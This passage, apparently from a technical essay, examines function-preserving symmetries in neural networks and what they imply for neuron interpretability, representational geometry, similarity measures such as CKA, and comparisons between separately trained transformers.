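Any single weight in a reader is arbitrary within limits. The reader (2, 1) has length 2.24, so a suitable rotation can give its first entry any value between −2.24 and 2.24. That choice determines the second entry except for its sign. In the Llama model, the query readers of one layer form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Some rotation of the stream makes all 8,386,560 entries above the diagonal of this matrix zero, one for each free angle. An engineer could leave these zeros out of the file without losing anything, but would still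 have to store the other 99.9% of the weights.

The value of almost any single weight is therefore arbitrary, but the list as a whole is not, because 8 billion random numbers would not produce the same outputs. Premise 1 requires only the weaker claim that all the values can change together without changing the outputs. The small percentage rules out the popular version of the argument, in which rotation shows that the stored numbers are mostly noise. It is compatible with the geometric view, whose defenders can say that the remaining 99.9% describes relations between vectors.

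### Whether the list is complete

The total above is a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues note that the full set of transformations that leave the outputs unchanged is often hard to characterise, so researchers usually study particular families. For a few simple architectures, mathematicians have proved that the known families account for all of them.

The classic result concerns tanh networks with a single hidden layer. In *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map* (1992), Héctor Sussmann proved that two such networks with the same function differ only in the order and signs of their hidden units, provided that neither has superfluous units. A unit is superfluous if its outgoing weights are zero, if its activation is the same for every input, or if it duplicates another unit up to sign. In *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*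 (1993), Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen studied tanh networks with more layers and described the reorderings and sign flips as a finite group. For a single hidden layer of n units, the group has 2ⁿ · n! members, or 8 when n = 2.

For these networks, the function determines the size of every weight. A network with one tanh unit that computes y = 3 tanh(2x) must have the weights 2 and 3 or the weights −2 and −3. The sign flip changes both numbers, so premise 1 still holds literally, but the flip doesn't show that the sizes of the weights are irrelevant, because it leaves them unchanged. How far the rotation argument applies therefore depends on the architecture. Transformers permit continuous changes because in some places, such as the residual stream, no operation treats the coordinates separately.

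ReLU networks have further redundancy that reordering and rescaling do not explain. Three hidden units are enough for an example:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

For the input (3, −1), the left side is 3 + 0 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 1 + 2. The two sides always agree because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three inputs to the units add up to zero. Flipping the sign of every incoming weight normally changes a ReLU network's output, but it doesn't here because these particular weights cancel. GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity, so the example works for them too.

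Deeper networks allow more weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged. Suppose a second layer receives the activations h₁ and h₂, which are never negative because they come from ReLU units. A unit that computes ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1) is always 0, so its outgoing weight can take any value. In a pair of units that compute ReLU(2h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂), ReLU never receives a negative number and so has no effect, which makes mixing the units possible again. If the output is their sum, for example, the units ReLU(3h₁) and ReLU(3h₂) give the same result.

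In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call these cases hidden symmetries. They proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights have no hidden symmetries. Their estimates for networks with random starting weights suggest that hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper and rarer as they get wider. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in how much freedom they have to change their weights without changing their outputs, and a count such as the one for the Llama model includes only the freedom that all settings of the weights share.

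### What queries can reveal

Function-preserving transformations also limit what an outsider can learn about a model's weights. Suppose someone can send a transformer any number of inputs, see every output to unlimited precision, and use some procedure to estimate the weights from those outputs. A second model with the same weights, except that its residual stream has been rotated, gives the same output for every input. The procedure therefore returns the same estimate for both models, and that estimate can be right for at most one of them. Queries alone cannot determine a transformer's weights more precisely than up to such a rotation.

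The proof assumes no knowledge of how the model was trained. Someone who has that knowledge may have reason to think some coordinate systems are more likely than others. If training tends to leave extreme values on a few axes, as Elhage and colleagues found, a rotation that produces such values is a better guess than one that spreads them out. This evidence comes from how the weights were produced, which is different for a rotated copy even though it computes the same function.

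### Neurons as a privileged basis

The architecture itself provides a privileged basis in the hidden units, also called neurons. Rotating the stream does not affect their activations. The general changes to a hidden layer that leave the outputs unchanged can renumber a neuron, rescale it, or flip its sign if it is a tanh or gated unit, but they cannot mix it with other neurons.

A statement such as "this neuron responds to V shapes" therefore holds for every model that these transformations can produce from the original. The transformations can change the weights into the neuron, which counts against locating its role in particular numbers. But a table of distances among the hidden representations would also omit that role, because distances do not show which directions are the axes.

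The architecture singles out these axes, but they may not line up with anything a person would recognise. For years, many researchers thought that they usually did not. They had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still calls polysemanticity widespread in language models. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If superposition is common, the meaningful directions run across many neurons, and a single axis tells us little. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites 2023 work by Gurnee and others, who found that many neurons in several language models were polysemantic but that researchers could recover concepts cleanly from small combinations of them.

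In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish the earlier view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he and his co-authors had presented it as a mixture of unrelated things, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

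Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to more related features as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In an experiment that bears on superposition, he also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron stood for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If small networks packed unrelated features together for lack of room, their neurons should have become incoherent instead.

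The percentages in this debate are based on different samples and criteria. They come from the essay and from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* is the source for the criterion that matches the 2023 figure.

| Network | Sample | Criterion | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captured over half the variance in the neuron's activation | 1.7% | *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* |
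| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% | Hindustan Times |
| Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits | One main job per pole | Roughly 90% | Cammarata |
| InceptionV1 with an improved architecture | Last layer | Easily interpretable | 99–100% | Cammarata |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, strongly positive or strongly negative. In Qwen3-32B, about another 7% of poles had two related roles, and between 2% and 4% were not yet understood. Multiplying a gated unit's u by −1 swaps its two poles without changing the function, so the choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary.

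GPT-2 XL provides the most useful comparison because the network is the same in both rows. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 70% in 2026 must therefore come from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both. Sampling error explains little of it, since the margin of error with 500 neurons is about four percentage points. A neuron could fail the 2023 test and pass the later one because an explanation can name the neuron's main topic correctly and still miss half the variation in its activation. In *I Can See Everything*, a sympathetic review, thezvi also says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

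Cammarata concedes much of this. He writes that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as one thing, and that a single score is only a rough guide. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In the small samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% for strong activations.

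Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this flexibility. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, that several of its examples still look polysemantic, and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". If any chain of related meanings counts as a single meaning, part of the high percentage follows from the definition. Cammarata would answer that the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many do. Unlike an arbitrary mixture, a family of related meanings reveals something about how the network groups its inputs.

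Others doubt how much the findings show. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that a neuron with an innocent meaning could play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with another. If so, even a complete dictionary of neurons would not explain what their combinations do.

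In a companion paper from November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues replace some of these judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that runs only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron they tested. Using the description, another model could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Where a neuron was strongly active, activations simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

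The 95% is the weakest of these results, because even a vague description can separate relevant passages from random ones. The 73% comes from a stricter test, but one that covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

The result for weak activations is the most informative about the choice of axes, because whether a vector has a few large values among many small ones depends on the coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn (1, 0, 0, 0), which has a single large value, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). After a random rotation of a large hidden layer, the activations would follow a bell curve. The strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the vector's squared length, so setting the rest to zero would remove most of the vector. The model tolerates this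 cut when it is made along its actual neurons, which suggests that training has made use of the axes that the architecture provides.

### Preferred axes in the residual stream

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested whether the residual stream of a trained model has preferred axes. They measured the kurtosis of its coordinates, a statistic that is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and higher when a few of them are extreme. If the axes were no different from random directions, the kurtosis would have been close to 3. It was far higher because of the few very large coordinates described earlier.

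They also trained a transformer with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and each layer, so that no two layers shared the same axes. This transformer learned about as well as an ordinary one. So a transformer does not need preferred axes in its residual stream, although ordinary training produces them.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the suspected cause in *From Attention to Activation*. They ran the Adam algorithm in randomly rotated coordinates and modified the softmax in the attention layers. The kurtosis of the hidden states fell from 1,657 to 3.1, close to the value expected when no direction is special.

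## Whether the outputs fix distances and angles

According to premise 3, a network's geometry is what function-preserving transformations leave unchanged. For learned behaviour (again meaning the function) to lie in that geometry, distances and angles must be both necessary and sufficient for the function. They are not necessary if a network with different distances and angles can compute the same function, and they are not sufficient if a network with the same distances and angles can compute a different one.

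### The same outputs with different angles

Suppose a layer represents two inputs as a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), and the rest of the network only takes the inner product of each with the weight vector (2, 1). The outputs are 3 and 1. The vectors a and b are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is now 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. If the weight vector changes to (1, 1), the outputs are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1.

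Replacing each representation h with Dh, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the outputs unchanged if the reader W becomes WD⁻¹. The inner product of two representations changes from hᵀg to hᵀDᵀDg, so D preserves all inner products only if it is orthogonal. Other choices of D can change them by arbitrarily large amounts. When the representations of n inputs are linearly independent, some invertible matrix maps them to any other n linearly independent vectors, and a linear reader can compensate for it.

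In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted an invertible matrix between the last hidden layer and the classifier layer of trained image-classification networks, and multiplied the classifier layer's weights by the matrix's inverse. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of representations changed by 0.13 on average. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the average change was 0.05.

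Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The overlap, counted as shared neighbours divided by all the neighbours on either list, averaged 0.72 in both networks. This means that fewer than two neighbours in ten changed, not about 28% as Cain reads it, because two lists that share eight of their ten entries have an overlap of only 8/12 = 0.67. Stronger distortions changed more neighbours, and a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave 37% of the photographs a different nearest neighbour. A rotation changed no cosines.

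The inserted matrix is an extra component. If the hidden units use ReLU, their own weights generally cannot produce the transformed vectors, because only reordering and positive rescaling commute with ReLU. Cain's experiment therefore shows which transformations a linear reader can compensate for, including some that the original architecture cannot produce. Cain also cautions that the residual connections and normalisation in transformers may restrict the possible transformations.

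Rescaling single ReLU units also changes distances, and it needs no extra component. In the tortuosity experiment in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, the effect of such rescaling ranged from −1.5% to +7.1% in individual runs. The paper therefore describes its results as geometry in the coordinates that training produced.

### Linear networks with small weights

In a network without nonlinear operations, any invertible matrix can transform one layer's output without changing the network's function, as long as the next layer reverses it. The same function therefore permits many geometries, and these networks show most clearly what selects one of them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used such networks to model how children learn categories. The networks received items such as a canary or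 an oak and learned to return their properties, such as being able to fly or having bark.

Two networks that started from large random weights learned the same map from items to properties, but the inner products between their hidden representations differed. Two networks that started from small random weights had nearly identical inner products, although their individual units had different activations. Saxe and colleagues attribute this to the size of the final weights. Small starting weights lead to a solution whose squared weights have nearly the smallest possible sum, and all solutions with the smallest sum are rotations or reflections of one another.

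A two-layer network can turn (x₁, x₂) into (4x₁, x₂) in different ways. It can leave the input unchanged in the first layer and multiply the first coordinate by 4 in the second, which gives a sum of squared weights of 1 + 1 + 16 + 1 = 19. It can also double the first coordinate in each layer, which gives the minimum sum, 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden representations have a cosine of 0 in the first network and 0.6 in the second. Both networks produce the same outputs, so the outputs don't fix this angle, but minimising the sum of squared weights fixes its cosine at 0.6.

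Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for two-layer linear networks. Without a preference for small weights, the hidden representations can take almost any arrangement. They chose weights that made the representations of the training items trace the outline of an elephant while every output on those items stayed correct. Minimising the sum of squared weights leads to a single table of inner products between the hidden representations. Minimising the combined size of the hidden representations and the second layer's weights also leads to a single table, but generally a different one. The geometry therefore depends on which quantity training keeps small.

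They also asked which solutions best withstand noise. Withstanding noise in the inputs did not require a particular geometry. The solutions that best withstood noise in the weights had small representations and small second-layer weights, and they all had the same geometry. Tolerance of noise in the weights counts as behaviour only in the wider sense, so behaviour in that sense is more closely tied to geometry.

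Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to classify handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned the same label to every training image. This is weaker than preserving the function, since the scores behind the labels could change, as could the labels of new images. The researchers also changed the geometry while preserving the function exactly, for example by adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Such units can move two representations far apart without affecting the output.

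### Where normalisation fixes the angles

Rotations of a transformer's residual stream preserve all distances. This differs from the results for linear readers because RMSNorm normalises the length of each vector before it reaches a reader.

Suppose the stream contains the vectors a = (1, 1), b = (1, −1) and c = (0, 1). RMSNorm leaves a and b unchanged and turns c into (0, 1.41), so the reader (2, 1) returns 3, 1 and 1.41. If the first coordinate in the stream is doubled, the normalised vectors become (1.26, 0.63), (1.26, −0.63) and (0, 1.41). The only reader that still returns 3 and 1 for the first two is (1.58, 1.58), but it returns 2.24 for the third, so no reader can reproduce all three original outputs.

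The readers cannot compensate because doubling one coordinate lengthened a and b but not c. If the readers respond to every direction of the stream, they can compensate for a linear change D only if D multiplies the length of every vector by the same factor. Such a D is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform rescaling, and the small constant ε in RMSNorm rules out the rescaling. The linear changes to the stream that the rest of the network can undo exactly are therefore the orthogonal ones, which preserve every distance and angle. They can also change the number of coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to embed a transformer's stream in a wider one while preserving all lengths and angles and the network's function.

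RMSNorm's gains, applied one step later, bring back the freedom to change angles. Suppose both gains are 1, so that the reader receives (1, 1) and (1, −1). Raising the first gain to 2 and halving the reader's first entry leaves the outputs at 3 and 1 but changes the cosine between the vectors the reader receives from 0 to 0.6. This is the example from the start of the section, and an ordinary transformer can carry it out with the weights it already has. If the stream is first rotated, suitable gains can give the vectors after one normalisation any inner product.

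Some researchers keep the gains separate from the weight matrices that follow them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that under this convention, if the gains differ from coordinate to coordinate, the only orthogonal changes still allowed are reorderings and sign flips. General rotations are ruled out, even though the network computes the same function under either convention.

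Where one measures the geometry therefore matters, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) emphasise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They propose that a claim about a model's function should hold under every function-preserving change the architecture allows at that place.

| Place in a transformer with RMSNorm | Linear changes that other weights can undo | Do angles survive? |
|---|---|---|
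| Residual stream | Rotations and reflections | Yes |
| After the gains of one normalisation | Rotations of the stream, followed by a separate rescaling of each coordinate | No |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Rotation and rescaling within each pair of coordinates | No |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | No |

Yao and colleagues use KeyDiff to show that this can matter in practice. KeyDiff saves memory when a language model processes long texts by discarding some of the stored keys, which it selects by the cosine similarity between keys. Two models that compute the same function can have different cosines between their keys, so KeyDiff may discard different tokens in each. The method may still work well on the models that people train, and Yao and colleagues do not dispute its performance, but they object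 to using these cosines to explain what the model computes.

The "yes" for the residual stream covers only the changes that leave the output the same in every transformer of this kind, and particular networks may allow others. For example, in a transformer with no layers between the embeddings and the head, doubling one token's embedding changes its distance from the others but has no effect on the output if ε is negligible, because the normalisation removes the extra length.

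### The same geometry with different outputs

Geometry is not sufficient to determine the network's function either. Rotating all of a layer's representations by the same angle, without also rotating the weights that read them, preserves every length, distance and angle in the layer but changes the function the network computes. In the earlier example, such a rotation reduced the output for (3, 4) from 10 to 2.

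Braun and colleagues point out that a network's function can also change without any change to its hidden layer, if the weights that read from that layer change. Their simulations used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, a common way of comparing networks with brains. How well the prediction worked depended mainly on the type of solution, such as whether the weights were as small as possible, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

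The geometry of a network's layers does not determine its behaviour, even when the outputs are included. In a language model that answers questions with "yes" or "no", swapping the two rows of the head that produce the scores for these words leaves all distances in the residual stream unchanged. It also preserves the distances between the lists of scores for different questions, because it reorders every list in the same way. The model now says "no" wherever it used to say "yes", but the distances do not reveal this change because they do not depend on which score belongs to which word.

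A similar difficulty in philosophy is known as Newman's objection. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that we would then know almost nothing about it, because if any relations are allowed, any collection with the right number of members can be arranged to fit the pattern. Structure is informative only when something outside it determines which relations are meant.

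The objection applies directly to anyone who can choose the inner product after seeing the vectors. Linearly independent representations are always orthogonal under some inner product, so the existence of such an inner product shows only that they are independent. Ordinary representational geometry is less vulnerable to the objection because it uses a definite inner product and labels each vector with its input, but it still doesn't connect the geometry to the outputs.

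The readers provide that connection. In every successful example above, representation and reader changed together, and the result of applying one to the other stayed the same:

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh.

The outputs stayed at 3 and 1 when the angle changed because this relation was preserved. The output fell from 10 to 2 because the relation was not preserved, although the angles did not change. For queries and keys, the corresponding relation is the score of each pair. Premise 3 is correct if it refers to the relation between representations and their readers, with the network's inputs at one end and its labelled outputs at the other. Distances among the representations themselves stay unchanged in some places but not in others.

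A reader and a representation also change differently under a change of coordinates, even when both are stored as lists of the same length. Suppose researchers find that the reader (2, 1) detects some property, and then add the vector (2, 1) to representations to strengthen that property. Doubling the first coordinate of the representations turns the added vector into (4, 1) and the reader into (1, 1). The reader's response to the added vector is still 5, but the two vectors, which were identical, are now 31 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues conclude that comparing the direction of a reader with that of an added vector already assumes an inner product.

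### Geometry as a product of training

The most natural reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the distances in that network are facts about it even if other weights could have computed the same outputs. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that such distances are facts about the weights together with the procedure that produced them, and that anyone making a more general claim has to show that the distances recur across training runs.

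*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to expect some distances and angles to recur across separately trained networks. Plain gradient descent does not treat all invertible changes of coordinates alike. It learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, so stretching a direction changes the course of training. Rotating the activations does not change the range of outcomes, provided the starting weights come from a distribution that favours no direction, such as a bell curve. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that separately trained networks agree on the directions in which their representations vary most, and that distances between representations are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one picture to another.

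They also had a mathematical reason not to ignore all invertible transformations. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, and the representations of the inputs are linearly independent. An invertible matrix can carry any such set onto any other, so a measure that ignores invertible transformations gives every such layer the same score. This is a practical form of Newman's difficulty. Some image networks have layers with more units than there are pictures in their training set, so even the whole set would be too small for such a measure.

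Their own measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It first subtracts the average representation from each representation. It then makes one table of inner products for each network, K and L, with a row and a column for every input, and computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all entries. The result is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a single number leaves CKA unchanged.

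Stretching one direction changes CKA. Take four inputs with the representations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the first coordinate is doubled, the CKA between the old and new vectors is 80 / √(32 · 272) = 0.86, although a linear reader can produce the same outputs from either set. CKA stays stable only under mild invertible transformations, though Cain suggests that it tends to be stable under invertible transformations. With 100 equally varied directions instead of two, stretching one of them far enough would bring CKA down to 0.1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* tested similarity measures on image networks before and after a rescaling of their units that preserved the function. All eight measures that returned a value showed some difference between the two versions.

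Two networks may therefore compute the same thing even if their CKA is low. They may also compute different things when it is high, because the layers that follow an identical layer can differ. Kornblith and colleagues defend using distances to describe what training tends to produce. Their argument applies to plain gradient descent but is weaker for Adam, whose updates depend on the axes. It also replaces premise 3 with an empirical claim that researchers can test by comparing networks from separate training runs.

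### An inner product chosen by meaning

Another reply is to accept that the function does not determine the inner product, and to choose one for its meaning. At its last step, a language model scores each token by the inner product of a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, for any invertible matrix A, replacing λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ and γ with A(γ − γ₀), where γ₀ is the same for all tokens, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024 to choose A so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a noun's language and its gender, are at right angles. They called the result a causal inner product. It also removes the mismatch between readers and added vectors, because a concept then has the same direction for both.

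They put this into practice with whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which the token vectors vary equally in every direction. Unlike ordinary cosines, the angles between whitened vectors do not depend on the coordinates, because whitening a set of vectors before and after any invertible linear change gives the same result up to a rotation. Cain recommends whitening for this reason. The four vectors of the CKA example vary equally in both directions, so after their first coordinate has doubled, whitening halves it again and restores the original angles.

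Park and colleagues reported that, under this inner product, related concepts in the language model Gemma-2B form regular patterns. For example, the direction for "animal" was at a right angle to the direction that separates mammals from other animals, and the categories of animals formed the corners of a solid.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories that should not show such patterns. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way. Categories of unrelated words, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also formed solids. The patterns appeared even when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors.

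The whitening explains this. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Any made-up hierarchy of tokens then satisfies the predicted relations, whatever the model has learned. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in many dimensions are still nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

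After this critique, the right angles no longer count as evidence that the model organises its concepts in this way, because random data produce them too. The inner product is still a reasonable convention for relating readers to added vectors. The angles would support the claim about the model only if they differed from those that random categories give. Whitening makes such a difference hard to achieve, because it makes angles independent of the coordinates by removing the differences in size that might have distinguished one network from another.

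### What equal probabilities imply

So far, the comparison has been between a network and a modified version of itself. Identifiability theorems cover any two models that give the same probabilities for the next token, however they came about. Let f(x) be the vector that the head receives for the text x, and g(y) the head's row of weights for the token y. For a reference token y₀, the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities is

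log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ has the same probabilities, it has the same differences. Now choose d tokens for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, where d is the number of coordinates of f. Write these vectors as the rows of a matrix L, and the corresponding vectors of the second model as the rows of L′. Then Lf(x) = L′f′(x) for every text x. If the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, L′ has an inverse, and

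f′(x) = (L′)⁻¹L f(x).

The final representations of the two models are therefore the same up to an invertible linear transformation. *All or None* (2024) credits this result to earlier work and extends it to models that do not meet the conditions on the spans or that have different numbers of dimensions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises the consequence as follows: under specific conditions, the linear properties of concepts hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. If four representations form a parallelogram in one model, the corresponding four also form a parallelogram in the other, but its angles may be different.

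The result is stronger with RMSNorm. If we move the gains into the head in both models and ignore ε, all the vectors f(x) and f′(x) have length √d, so the matrix (L′)⁻¹L maps points on a sphere to points on the same sphere. If the texts are varied enough that the points f(x) lie on no other ellipsoid centred on the origin, only a rotation or reflection can do this. Two such models with the same probabilities must therefore have the same angles among their last normalised representations, even if neither was made by rotating the other. This is the best case for premise 3, because here the function and the architecture together determine the geometry.

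The result covers only one place in the network and requires the probabilities to match exactly, but those of separately trained models do not. Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose probabilities differ very little by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose representations are very dissimilar and not related by any linear transformation.

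### Knowledge matrices

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* proposes replacing hidden representations with a "knowledge matrix", which stays the same under every function-preserving transformation. Near almost every input, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant, Jx + c. The knowledge matrix for an input x is J with each column multiplied by the corresponding coordinate of x, and with c added as a last column. Each row therefore sums to one of the network's outputs.

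The XOR network computes x₁ − x₂ near the input (3, 1), so J = (1, −1) and c = 0. The knowledge matrix is the single row (3, −1, 0), which sums to the output, 2. Tripling the first unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 does not change this row. A network of a different shape that computes the same function near (3, 1) would have the same row. Knowledge matrices for one input and one set of outputs always have the same dimensions, so the paper can use them to compare three image-recognition networks of different designs directly.

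The matrix does not exist at inputs where a ReLU unit is exactly at its threshold, and it loses information where an input coordinate is 0. It contains essentially the same information as a familiar calculation that multiplies the slope of each output by the input. The matrix is invariant because it describes the function near one input. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal steps, and researchers usually examine representations to learn about those steps.

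The paper also reports that ordinary hidden representations worked better for detecting adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Detectors that used the activations of the last hidden layer outperformed those that used knowledge matrices in five of six designs and against all 16 kinds of attack. Such a detector works with one fixed network, whose coordinates do not change between training the detector and using it, so it does not matter that another network with the same function could have different distances.

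## What separately trained networks have in common

If learned behaviour lies in geometry, two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights should end up with different weights but the same distances among their representations. Two networks count as behaving the same if they give similar outputs on the task's inputs, since separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function. Their representations have the same geometry if a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift, maps one set onto the other.

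### Content as position in a space

Philosophers debated a version of this prediction before anyone could test it on large networks. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a mental state (what the state is about) is its position in a space with one axis for each neuron's activity. On this view, which became known as state-space semantics, the point for seeing orange would be close to the point for seeing red and far from the point for seeing blue.

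Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that a position means nothing until someone says what the axes are. Two brains have different neurons, and different numbers of them, so they share no axes. Matching neurons by what they respond to would not help, because it explains the content of a position by the content of the axes, which it leaves unexplained.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that one can instead compare the distances between each network's representations. Suppose one network represents red, orange and blue as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and another represents them as (5, 5), (5, 6) and (2, 5). All the coordinates differ, but in both networks red is 1 away from orange and 3 away from blue, and orange is about 3.16 away from blue. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours and found that the distances in one network correlated strongly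 with those in another, even when the networks had different input codes and different numbers of hidden units.

Comparing distances removes the need for shared axes, but someone must still know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they had chosen the colours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem for current research. It argues that similarity between models does not settle what their representations are about, and that settling it requires analysing how each system uses its representations in its tasks.

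### Rotations between image networks

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, tested whether rotations relate the representations in separately trained image classifiers. They trained 40 networks, 20 on a set of photographs with 10 classes and 20 on a set with 100. In each group of 20, ten networks had a simple design and ten had a deeper design called ResNet18. For each layer, they looked for a shared set of representations that every network's own representations would match after a transformation that can rotate but not stretch. They fitted the transformations on some images and tested them on others.

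The shared set explained 91% of the variance at the last hidden layer of the simple networks for the 10-class photographs and 89% for the 100-class ones. It explained less in their earlier layers and in ResNet18. Agreement between the networks grew during training, so their common design cannot explain all of it.

Lu and colleagues attribute the agreement to the shared images and the shared objective, and the objective may explain much of the result at the last layer. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho showed that long training of a classifier draws the representations of each class towards a single point and places these points at equal distances from one another. The last-layer representations of any two networks that reach this state differ only by rotation and scale, even if the networks used different features to reach it. The objective influences the earlier layers less directly, so they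 are a better test of what the networks learned, and the rotations fit less well there.

### Transformers trained from different seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), the most detailed recent test, compared transformers of the same design that began training from different random weights. The smaller design has 104,448 weights, two layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It takes strings of brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested and whether they are valid. Five of these networks shared fixed embeddings and output weights, and five were fully independent. The larger design is Pythia-70m, a public language model with 71 million weights and a residual stream of 512 numbers. McCann used nine separately trained copies of it.

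The test relies on sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into readable features. An autoencoder's encoder computes which features are present in a stream vector and how strongly. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction per feature. Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always returning the average vector, and a negative score is worse than that.

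McCann trained an autoencoder on one network and applied it to another network's stream. It generally failed. McCann then fitted a rotation R to the two networks' activations on the same inputs. If the rows of A₀ and A₁ are the centred stream vectors of the two networks, R is the orthogonal matrix that minimises

‖A₁R − A₀‖,

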